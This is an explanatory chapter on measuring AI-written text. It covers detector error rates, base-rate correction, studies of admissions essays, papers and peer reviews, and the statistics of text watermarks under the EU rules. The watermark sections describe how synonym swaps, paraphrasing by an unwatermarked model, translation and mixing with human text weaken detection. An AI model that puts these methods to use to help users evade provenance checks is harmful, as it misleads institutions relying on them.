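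Drafts are most useful as evidence when a university tells students in advance to keep them. Many honest students keep no earlier versions unless told to, so missing drafts mean little unless a clear rule required them, in which case they are strong evidence of AI use. A student can fake a draft history by retyping AI text, so the table gives AI users a 10% chance of having one.

A student's earlier writing addresses the composite null hypothesis directly, because it shows how that student writes. The simplest check is to run the same detector on essays the student wrote under supervision. If it flags six out of ten, its false-positive rate for this student is around 60%, and another flag is very weak evidence, because the likelihood ratio would be below 2 even with perfect power. If it flags none of the ten, the rate could still be as high as 26%, so this check is much better at identifying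 an unsuitable detector than at confirming a good one. Newby was in his first semester, so Adelphi probably had little supervised writing to compare. But LaCombe could have asked the tutor who had worked on the essay with Newby whether there were drafts and how much of the wording was Newby's own.

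## How much of a large collection is AI-written: college admissions essays

How much a flag on Newby's essay meant depended on the base rate of AI essays at Adelphi. The university could have estimated that rate fairly well even with a detector too inaccurate to justify accusing any one student. The estimate for a large collection depends on how many essays the detector gets wrong, not which ones, and anyone who knows how often it errs can correct the total.

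A poor detector might flag 60% of AI-written essays and 20% of human-written ones. In a collection of 10,000 essays, 3,000 of them AI-written, it would flag 1,800 AI essays and 1,400 human ones. Nearly half the flags would be wrong, so no university should act on an individual flag. But an analyst who knows both rates can use the total of 3,200 flags to estimate the true AI-written share of 30%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way.

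### Correcting a flagged share

Flags come from two groups, so

flagged share = true share × power + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

The numerator is how many more flags the collection has than an all-human collection would produce. The denominator is how many more flags an all-AI collection would produce than an all-human one. Epidemiologists call this fraction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease, and the same correction can be used to count bots on a social network.

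Suppose a detector with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate flags 12% of 10,000 essays. The estimated share of AI-written essays is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 12.4%. The flagged share has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000), or 0.32 percentage points. Dividing by 0.89 gives a standard error of 0.37 points for the estimate, so its 95% margin of error is about ±0.7 points.

That margin holds only if the error rates are exact. The next table shows the results if the real false-positive rate is 0.5% or 1.5% instead of the assumed 1%.

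| Flagged share of 10,000 essays | True share if the rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 1.5% | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12.8% | 12.4% | 11.9% | ±0.7 points |
| 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | ±0.3 points |
| 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | below zero | ±0.2 points |

The half-point mistake matters almost as much as sampling error when 12% of essays are flagged, and nearly twice as much as sampling error when 1.9% are flagged. In the second case, the estimate could be off by half its value. Collecting more essays reduces only the sampling error. With a million essays, the sampling margin in the first row shrinks to 0.07 points, but the half-point mistake doesn't change. An estimate below zero at least shows that an assumed error rate is wrong or that the flagged share came out low by chance.

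An error in the false-positive rate affects the estimate in proportion to the human-written share of the collection, and an error in power affects it in proportion to the AI-written share. When AI text is rare, nearly all the effort should therefore go into measuring the false-positive rate. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human-written essays.

A small calibration set can make the corrected estimate too imprecise to be useful. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured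 on only 32 uninfected people.

### Six years of applications

Admissions essays have an unusually good calibration set because universities keep old applications. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel obtained all 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each contained at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to attest that they had no prohibited writing help and, from 2023, that they had not used generative AI.

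The 2022 deadline fell on 1 December, one day after the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. Those essays were written for the same programme as the later ones and answer mostly the same questions, so they match the later essays much more closely than a vendor's general test set would.

The researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on every essay. Both label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero adds a level of confidence. Before scoring, they removed headers and copies of the essay questions. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of which had been labelled "AI". Skipping this step would have added far more "AI" flags than the detectors' errors on clean text do.

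| What counts as AI | Essays wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Essays flagged, 2025 | Applicants flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 29.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | 32.6% | 60.0% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 44.9% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
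| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 23.2% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 34.5% | 63.0% |

Applicant rates are higher than essay rates because a single flagged essay is enough to flag an applicant. The main results are based on the strictest GPTZero rule. Under that rule, 21.8% of applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. The 2025 rate was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. The researchers found no sign that the detector wrongly flagged international applicants more often, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in use.

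The old essays also bear on Garland's worry that a few honest students might face repeated false flags. In 2022, Pangram's looser rule wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants, or about 1.2 essays per flagged applicant. If the errors had come mainly from a small group whose normal prose looks AI-written, those applicants would have had several flagged essays each. In 2025, by contrast, applicants flagged by GPTZero's strict rule had about 2.6 flagged essays each.

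Correcting for an applicant-level false-positive rate of 0.8% lowers the headline figure only from 56.1% to 55.7% if GPTZero catches every AI user. If it catches only 80% of them, the true share is about 70%. Isley and colleagues could not measure power, because none of their essays was known to be AI-written. They relied on the low miss rates that Jabarian and Imas found for text written entirely by AI, and they think their own figures are probably too low.

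The two detectors differ by ten percentage points on applicants in 2025, far more than sampling or false positives can explain. They also show opposite trends. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" fell from 40.7% to 34.5%, while GPTZero's high-confidence equivalent rose from 38.0% to 44.9%. Either Pangram missed more of the newer AI text or the two products define "mixed" differently, and we can't tell which from these data. The share has clearly risen steeply since 2022, but its exact level depends on the detector.

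### What AI use cost the applicants

In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission, even though the admissions office did not run essays through a detector. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 features of each application, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters. Their method uses the rest of the file to predict both AI use and admission, then measures how the unpredicted parts of the two are related. After this adjustment, the penalty shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who had 2.3 flagged essays.

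AI use tended to improve the essays, which hides part of the penalty. With essay quality also held constant, the penalty was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 for the average user. Pangram's labels gave similar results. Something not recorded in the file could still explain part of the gap. The comparison group also includes AI users the detector missed, so the estimates describe only detectable AI use. The researchers left out admissions for 2025 because the programme had overhauled its process after seeing their early results.

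To test how staff could have penalised AI writing that nobody had checked for, five of them each read up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI, and rated how likely each was to be AI-written. A randomly chosen AI essay got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 70% of the time. Of the essays that staff placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero had classed 68% as AI.

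But half the essays in that experiment were AI-written by design. GPTZero flagged only 22% of essays in the 2024 pool, and at that rate the same suspicion would be right about 37% of the time. Staff also gave lower quality marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's label. If such suspicions led to the lower marks, many applicants who wrote their own essays were marked down too.

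### Scientific papers: counting words instead of classifying documents

Some estimates don't use a detector. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) started with 379 style words, such as "these", "potential" and "delves", that became much more common after ChatGPT. They fitted a straight line to each word's use from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025 to estimate how often people would have used the word that year without AI.

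By that estimate, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The correction formula applies here, with the word as the flag and 33% as its false-positive rate. Nobody knows the power, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these", but it can't exceed 100%. Putting 100% into the formula gives 0.17/0.67, so at least 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted.

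A group of words works better than a single word because almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so the assumption of 100% power is nearly true. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded any that made the estimate too noisy, and kept the one with the highest lower bound. In their comparison of countries, 83% of papers already contained at least one word from the group in 2022. Finding such a word in a single paper is therefore very weak evidence that its author used AI, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2. Across 1.2 million papers, though, the rise to 95% in 2025 was enough to estimate that 68% of that year's papers were AI-assisted, with a standard error of 2 points.

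With the group of words best suited to full papers, the estimate reached 89% for December 2025. That counts every paper with signs of AI in any section, even if the AI only made light edits, so it doesn't conflict with the 29% of admissions essays that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written. The estimate also depends on the length of the text. In random excerpts of 255 words, it was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods.

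In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to 1.12 million papers up to September 2024. They had a model rewrite human abstracts, measured word frequencies in the rewrites, and found the mix of human and AI frequencies that best fit the real collection. This method measures power instead of assuming it is 100%, but the result depends on the model and the prompt. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies of this type estimated AI use in computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%.

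### Peer reviews

Estimates of AI use in peer reviews depend heavily on how AI writing is defined. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on 2021 reviews and AI imitations of them, then applied it to later reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews for 2022, none of 1,887 for 2023, 133 of 1,818 for 2024 and 392 of 1,961, or 20%, for 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from zero in 2022 to 12% in 2025. The near-zero results in the early years rule out a high false-positive rate, but the classifier's power is less certain. Shen and Wang report power only for the classifier's own training examples, all from one DeepSeek model. If it caught half of real AI reviews, the actual share at ICLR in 2025 would be 40%.

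*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the company's own analysis of all of the roughly 70,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with a rival on the reviews of about 600 of the papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated, and the rival classed 5%. Most of the difference comes from reviews that a person drafted and AI reworked. With those included, the totals are 56% for Pangram and 66% for the rival. The detectors differ nearly fivefold on the share of fully AI-generated reviews, which is the figure a conference needs if it forbids AI-written reviews but allows AI polishing.

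Complaints from authors provide an outside check on Pangram, an AI-text detector. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports 58 cases in which ICLR authors accused a specific reviewer of using AI. Pangram had classed 50 of these reviews (86%) as fully AI-generated. That rate probably overstates the detector's power on other AI-written reviews, because authors mostly complain about blatant cases.

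### When human writing changes

All of these estimates come from comparing new text with human writing from before ChatGPT. If people's own writing has become more like AI's since then, the false-positive rate has risen and the estimates are too high. Researchers can't check this on recent text, because nobody knows which of it is human.

To measure how much ordinary change in writing inflates estimates of AI use, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, pretended that language models had arrived in 2010. They built the estimator that Liang and colleagues use on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later ones, all written by humans. The estimated AI share of sentences rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020, so a decade of ordinary change added almost 13 percentage points to the error. Writing may have changed faster since 2022, as people now read a great deal of AI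 prose and may pick up its habits.

The word-count method is open to the same error. Holzwarth and colleagues checked it on simulated data and recovered the true share to within 2 points, but the simulation supplied the correct human word rates, so it did not test the straight-line forecast. By a rough calculation from their figures, if people's use of the marker words in 2025 were 2 points higher than forecast, the 68% estimate for all countries would fall to about 63%, and the finding that most biomedical papers involve AI would still hold. The estimate for mainly English-speaking countries, where 92% of papers contained one of the words even in 2022, would fall much further, from 37% to less than 15%.

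Marker words can also become rarer over time. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows "delve" and "intricate" declining in abstracts after March and April 2024, about when researchers publicly linked them to AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds a similar rise and fall in the main text of papers as models change. A fixed word list then loses power, and the estimate is too low.

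One safeguard is to check whether the flagged share was steady in the years before ChatGPT. In the admissions data, Pangram's "AI" label was steady, flagging 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants each year. Under the looser rule that also counts "mixed", the share rose from 6.3% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2022, more than chance would explain. Anyone using that rule for 2025 would have to guess its false-positive rate for that year.

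Ren and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to train a classifier on known AI text and the unlabelled new collection. This requires no recent writing certified as human. In the 2010 experiment, the classifier's accuracy on human text stayed at about 90%, but it was worse at catching AI text and may not remain accurate after many more years of drift. Pangram's estimates for 2023 and 2025 were close to those of this method, which suggests that drift has so far had little effect on the accuracy of a large, regularly updated detector.

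### When the models change

New models affect power instead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite abstracts, and Pangram detected AI involvement in only 34% of them. The company behind Pangram reported catching 99.5% of the model's text, perhaps because it tested longer or more typical passages. After an update in May, the detector did much better on the researchers' abstracts too.

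A gap of two months can greatly change an estimate. If all the AI text in the 10,000-essay example came from a model that the detector catches 34% of the time, the 12% flagged would mean a true share of 33%, not 12.4%. A flagged share that levels off may mean that writers have switched to a newer model. Analysts can guard against this by generating fresh samples from current models whenever they make an estimate, and by rescoring the whole collection after each detector update.

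### From a share to a person

Even an accurate estimate of the share of AI users in a group doesn't identify which members used AI. In 2025, 69% of the programme's international applicants submitted at least one flagged essay, so a randomly chosen one more likely than not had used AI. Accusing all of them for that reason would catch every AI user but also accuse every honest applicant. Power and the false-positive rate would both be 100%, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the accusations would provide no evidence about which applicants used AI.

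The share of AI-written essays is still useful as the base rate for judging a particular essay. As with Turnitin's scores, a flagged essay became more likely to be AI-written as AI use spread. If GPTZero's strict rule still flags human essays no more often than it did before ChatGPT, at most about 3% of the essays it flagged in 2023 were human, and at most about 1% in 2025.

In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS went from estimating the share of AI-written papers to making decisions about individual ones, in a section for position papers that had to be substantially human-written. As NeurIPS (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the AI-text detector Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one separately. It flagged every passage in 28% of the 969 submissions, and none in a control group of 159 papers from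 a similar conference in 2022. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is below 1.9% with 95% confidence. A rate of 1.9% could lower the estimated share only to about 27%, but it would also mean up to 18 wrongly flagged papers, which the organisers could not have ruled out from the control group alone. Larger tests of Pangram suggest that the real number is close to zero.

The organisers then made the test stricter by cutting the passages to about 100 words, and the share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review after considering the scores, the authors' declarations about AI use and their other submissions. They asked for the version histories of 123 more.

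A strict setting suits accusations but is poor for counting, because it misses some AI-written papers. Of ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write, only seven reached the 90% mark with the shorter passages. Correcting for this 70% power raises the estimated share from 12.7% to about 18%. But with only ten papers tested, the power could be anywhere between 35% and 93%, which puts the true share between 14% and 36%.

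## Watermarked text and the European 200-token rule

The estimates for admissions essays and peer reviews depend on people still writing as they did before ChatGPT, and on detectors keeping up with new models. Detecting a watermark depends on neither, but it only works for models that have one. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's output and that anyone with the secret key can detect. EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2026, and the accompanying code of practice applies this to passages of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Whether 200 tokens are enough depends on how strong the pattern is and how small the chance of a human text matching it must be.

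### From a secret key to a p-value

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability before a program draws one at random using those probabilities. In the green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the provider's secret key and the preceding tokens determine a split of the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, and the program slightly raises the chances of the green tokens before drawing. The split changes from one position to the next, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in another, and readers don't see a fixed set of words favoured throughout the text. The French AI company Mistral outlines the scheme in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, an account of its own newer watermark.

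To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the split at every position and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the key picks a green token half the time on average, whatever she writes, so her count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability that a text unrelated to the key would have at least as many green tokens. For 120 green tokens out of 200 it is about 0.3%, and for 150 out of 200 it is less than one in a trillion. An investigator who flags only texts with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 keeps the false-positive rate to at most 1 in 100,000.

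That rate comes from a calculation rather than a collection of human texts, and it is the same for every writer. This removes Garland's difficulty with students whose normal style is unknown. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a watermark test: the cap on false positives must hold for every possible source of human text. A student like Newby, whose prose both a detector and a professor flagged as machine-like, would face no higher risk of a false positive than anyone else.

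The limit that total variation distance places on detectors doesn't apply either, because it covers only tests that use the text alone. A key holder can also check whether the text depends on the key. Even if a model wrote exactly like one particular student, a key holder could still tell its essays from hers.

The calculation assumes that each token is an independent coin toss. A repeated phrase gets the same greens and reds each time, so the detector should count it only once. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, and check the result on a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The share of passages flagged stayed close to the calculated rate down to about 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, a million passages should produce only about ten false matches, too few to confirm the rate precisely.

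### Power at 200 tokens

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the green-token count has to exceed its average for human text by 4.265 standard deviations. For 200 tokens, that average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the cut-off is about 130 green tokens. Watermarked text that is 60% green averages 120 and reaches the cut-off only about 7% of the time, while text that is 75% green averages 150 and reaches it more than 99% of the time. The sample-size formula for proportions gives about 860 tokens for 95% power when the text is 60% green, and about 130 when it is 75% green.

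| Length | 60% green | 65% green | 75% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% | 9% | 80% |
| 200 tokens | 7% | 49% | over 99% |
| 400 tokens | 39% | 97% | over 99% |
| 860 tokens | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

The same watermark can produce both the 60% and the 75%. If the program triples the odds of a green token, green becomes 75% likely wherever the model is evenly split between green and red. Where only one token fits, tripling its odds changes nothing, and that token is green half the time. A text is therefore 75% green if every step offers an even choice, and 60% green if 40% of the steps do and the rest allow only one token.

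A test with 7% power still provides very strong evidence when it flags a text, because its likelihood ratio is 0.07 divided by the false-positive rate of 0.00001, or 7,000. If 1% of texts carry the watermark, about 99% of flagged texts are watermarked. Relaxing the false-positive rate to 1% raises the power to about 70%, but the likelihood ratio falls to 70 and only about 41% of flagged texts are watermarked.

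### How much freedom the model had

TextSeal builds on a method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022. Unlike the green-list scheme, this method doesn't change how often a model uses each word. The program uses the key and the last few tokens to calculate a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a token a probability p, the program calculates R^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. For example, if the model gives "grey" a probability of 80% and "overcast" 20%, and their R values are 0.3 and 0.9, the results are about 0.22 and 0.59, so the program picks "overcast". Over all possible keys, it would still pick "grey" exactly 80% of the time.

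Winning tokens tend to have a high R. The detector recalculates R for every token in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R). In a text unrelated to the key each value averages 1, and the total follows a known curve, the gamma distribution, from which the p-value follows exactly. For a watermarked text of T tokens, Sander and colleagues give the bound

average score ≥ T + 0.645 × H,

where H is the entropy of the text, a measure of how much freedom the model had in choosing words. A step with only one possible token adds nothing to H, and an even choice between two tokens adds 0.69.

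Power depends heavily on how often the model has a choice between tokens. For 200 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the cut-off score is about 266. If the model has an even choice between two tokens at every step, the score averages 300 and power is about 98%. If it has that choice at one step in four and no choice at the others, the score averages 225 and power is about 0.4%. Reaching 95% power takes about 170 tokens in the first case and about 2,400 in the second.

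Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, explains why the length rises so steeply. With Aaronson's score, the guaranteed detection length grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so text with a quarter of the entropy can need to be up to sixteen times as long. Lattimore's own test puts more weight on values of R very close to 1. If one word is highly likely at each step and the model picks something else with a small probability β, the length this test needs grows roughly as 1/β, not 1/β². Neither test can detect the watermark in text with no entropy.

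Another remedy is to give less weight to tokens that the model could hardly have chosen differently. In the example with one free step in four, a detector that could identify the free steps and ignore the rest would need only about 680 tokens. TextSeal approximates this by using a small language model to estimate the entropy at each position. On 400-token answers to general questions, this lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 63,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, only the weighted test would therefore detect more than half of the answers.

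He and colleagues prove a limit on the power of any detector when the watermark leaves the model's choices unaltered. Since a person might have written any given text, the test may flag that text under at most 1 in 100,000 keys. Each possible reply can therefore add at most 1 in 100,000 to the power. If a model has 1,000 equally likely replies to a question, power cannot exceed 1%. A 200-token passage with fifty choices between two equally likely tokens has about 10¹⁵ versions, so the limit in principle allows nearly full power, while the simple score reaches about 0.4%. But the proof covers schemes that plan a whole passage at once, which is hard for a chatbot that produces one token at a time.

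Anthropic watermarks text from its AI model, Claude, with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026), the signal is weak in short passages, in factual statements where only one word is right, and in most code. It may be undetectable when someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of a human-written text.

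### What the European rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The extra four months came from an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

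The 200-token rule comes from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, not from the Act. Bontcheva, Bechmann and four other independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190.

The Code generally requires files that can carry metadata, such as PDFs, to have both a signed label in the metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a reply copied from a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. According to the Code, the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text.

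Because of that lower reliability, providers may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need. The Code lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups, and allows the restriction only until better methods become standard. A university could therefore get access, but an accused student probably could not. Newby's parents ran two detectors themselves, but with restricted access a family would have to rely on the university to run the test and report the result.

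The Code also covers "forensic" detection, which looks for AI text without relying on a mark. Providers may offer it, but the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Pangram's trouble with newly released models and with humanizers supports their caution. Pangram rarely flagged human abstracts from before ChatGPT, but the task in the Code is harder, because the detector must recognise the output of the provider's own system after someone has removed the mark.

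Measure 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to achieve "a high level of reliability" and demonstrate "low error rates" on their own marked output and on other content, including texts of various lengths, but it sets no numerical error rate. Measure 3.3 requires them to test the mark against changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing and translation, but it sets no passing score. Until the EU endorses common benchmarks, providers test against internal ones.

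A reported detection rate is hard to interpret without a fixed false-positive rate. For 200-token texts that are 60% green, a provider could truthfully report either 70% or 7%, depending on the false-positive rate it used. The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, so a provider would also have to report power to show how often it detects watermarked text. But Measure 3.2 requires results by length, so regulators can ask for the power at 200 tokens at a false-positive rate they choose.

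### What the providers have measured

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report for China Science Daily, says that this rate and the 95% detection rate for 400-token passages are both for psychology texts, and that power is clearly lower for mathematics texts.

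| Watermark | Length tested | False-positive target | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
| TextSeal (Meta) | about 150 tokens on average | 0.1% | 63% |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The companies used different models and texts, so the table is not a ranking of their methods. Mistral compared several watermarks on the same material and found that its own performed better than textGrain, SynthID-Text and a newer version of TextSeal.

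None of these figures is for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens would fall to roughly 14% at that rate, and its 95% at 400 tokens to just under 40%. Mistral's result would fall to between 55% and 70%. Real scores may not follow bell curves in the tails, but a watermark that looks dependable at a 1% false-positive rate can miss most 200-token texts at the much lower rate that mass screening requires.

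Providers also give up some statistical power so that their chatbots' answers vary. With a single key, Aaronson's method gives the same answer every time someone enters the same prompt. TextSeal switches at random between two keys, and textGrain leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that textGrain's design makes detection harder when people edit the text. They work out how quickly the number of surviving watermarked tokens must grow with the length of the text for any test to work. For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model's most likely word has about a 90% chance at each step, their growth rates suggest that roughly 1,000 watermarked tokens must survive for textGrain in its basic form and 300 for Aaronson's method. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem leaves out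 constant factors.

### Editing and mixing

In Sander and colleagues' tests of TextSeal, the values of R at each position depended on the previous three tokens, so replacing one token spoils the check on that token and on the next three. Replacing 10% of tokens at random leaves about 66% of the checks intact (0.9⁴), and replacing 25% leaves about 32%. In a green-list scheme with the same three-token context, these edits would reduce a text that started at 75% green to 66% and 58% green, respectively. At 200 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, power would fall from over 99% to about 65% with 10% of tokens replaced, and to 2% with 25% replaced.

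OpenAI measured a similar decline. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Paraphrasing, translating or shortening a text can also hide the watermark. A student who wants to avoid detection could have a second, unwatermarked model reword the essay, with no more effort than using a humanizer.

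Human text around a watermarked passage also dilutes the signal. Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia articles of increasing length. Once the document passed about 4,000 tokens, a test of the whole document no longer detected the watermark, even at a p-value of 1%. A search for the most suspicious passages still detected it at 12,000 tokens, with a p-value below 1 in 10,000. But the search also largely failed when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document.

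Searching a long document for watermarked passages increases the risk of a chance match because there are more places for one to occur. For 12,000 tokens, TextSeal's search covers about 960 overlapping windows and picks the best of three strategies. A single window therefore needs a p-value of about 1 in 300 million to give an overall p-value of 1 in 100,000.

### Testing many keys

The same problem arises when an investigator doesn't know which model may have written a text. Each provider has its own key, often several. Mistral tested settings with up to 64 sets of eight keys. If an investigator tries 1,000 independent keys, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that a human text matches at least one is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. At a false-positive rate of 1% per key, 20 keys give an 18% chance of a false match.

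Dividing the allowed false-positive rate by the number of keys corrects for trying many keys. To keep the overall rate at 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 keys, each key's test must use a threshold of 1 in 100 million. For 95% power, this stricter threshold increases the text needed by about half, from 860 tokens to about 1,300 for the text that is 60% green, and from 130 to about 200 for the text that is 75% green. Readers can check that the correction was made only if whoever reports the match also reports how many keys they tried.

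The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by sending one query to several providers or by adding a public signpost that shows which detector to use. A signpost would be better statistically because it avoids testing the text against every key.

### What a match or a missing watermark proves

A match shows that the words depend on the key, but not that a model composed the text. Anthropic notes that a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the match would be as strong as if Claude had written the whole essay. Quoting a long watermarked passage may also produce a match. The false-positive rate doesn't cover these cases because it counts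 only chance matches.

Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the test has 7% power, failing to find a mark reduces the odds of AI authorship by only about 7%. Higher power helps only with text from models whose keys the investigator can test. Suppose that 20% of essays are AI-written, that half of those come from models the investigator can test for, and that the test detects 95% of the essays from those models. An essay without a detectable mark still has about a 12% chance of being AI-written.

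Such tests will not cover many models. OpenAI turns its watermark on by default only in the EU for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and lets businesses that use its models through the API choose whether to apply it. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide, but said in August that adding it to older Claude models would take some months. Providers of open models have little control, because these watermarks act on the random draw and leave the model unchanged, so anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can use an ordinary draw instead.

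For now, most people cannot check for a watermark. OpenAI has limited its detector to vetted researchers and specialist organisations. On 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

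## Counting bot accounts on Twitter

An ordinary post on Twitter (now X) has at most 280 characters, or about 60 tokens, far below the length at which the European code requires a watermark. Researchers estimating how many of the platform's accounts are bots have therefore studied the behaviour of whole accounts. In most of this work, a bot is an account that software operates instead of a person. A bot need not involve AI, since a simple script can repost weather warnings. Published estimates of the share of bots range from under 5% to 21%, but two critics who inspected flagged accounts by hand found hardly any bots.

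### How researchers reached 9–15%

The best-known estimate comes from Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*. They collected about 14 million accounts that tweeted in English and had posted at least 90 times in three months from October 2015. For each account, a program calculated 1,150 features, such as the gaps between posts, the number of followers and the mix of nouns and verbs, from up to 200 recent tweets and 100 mentions by others. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, turned these features into a score between 0 and 1. The program, first called BotOrNot and later Botometer, became the most widely used bot detector in social science.

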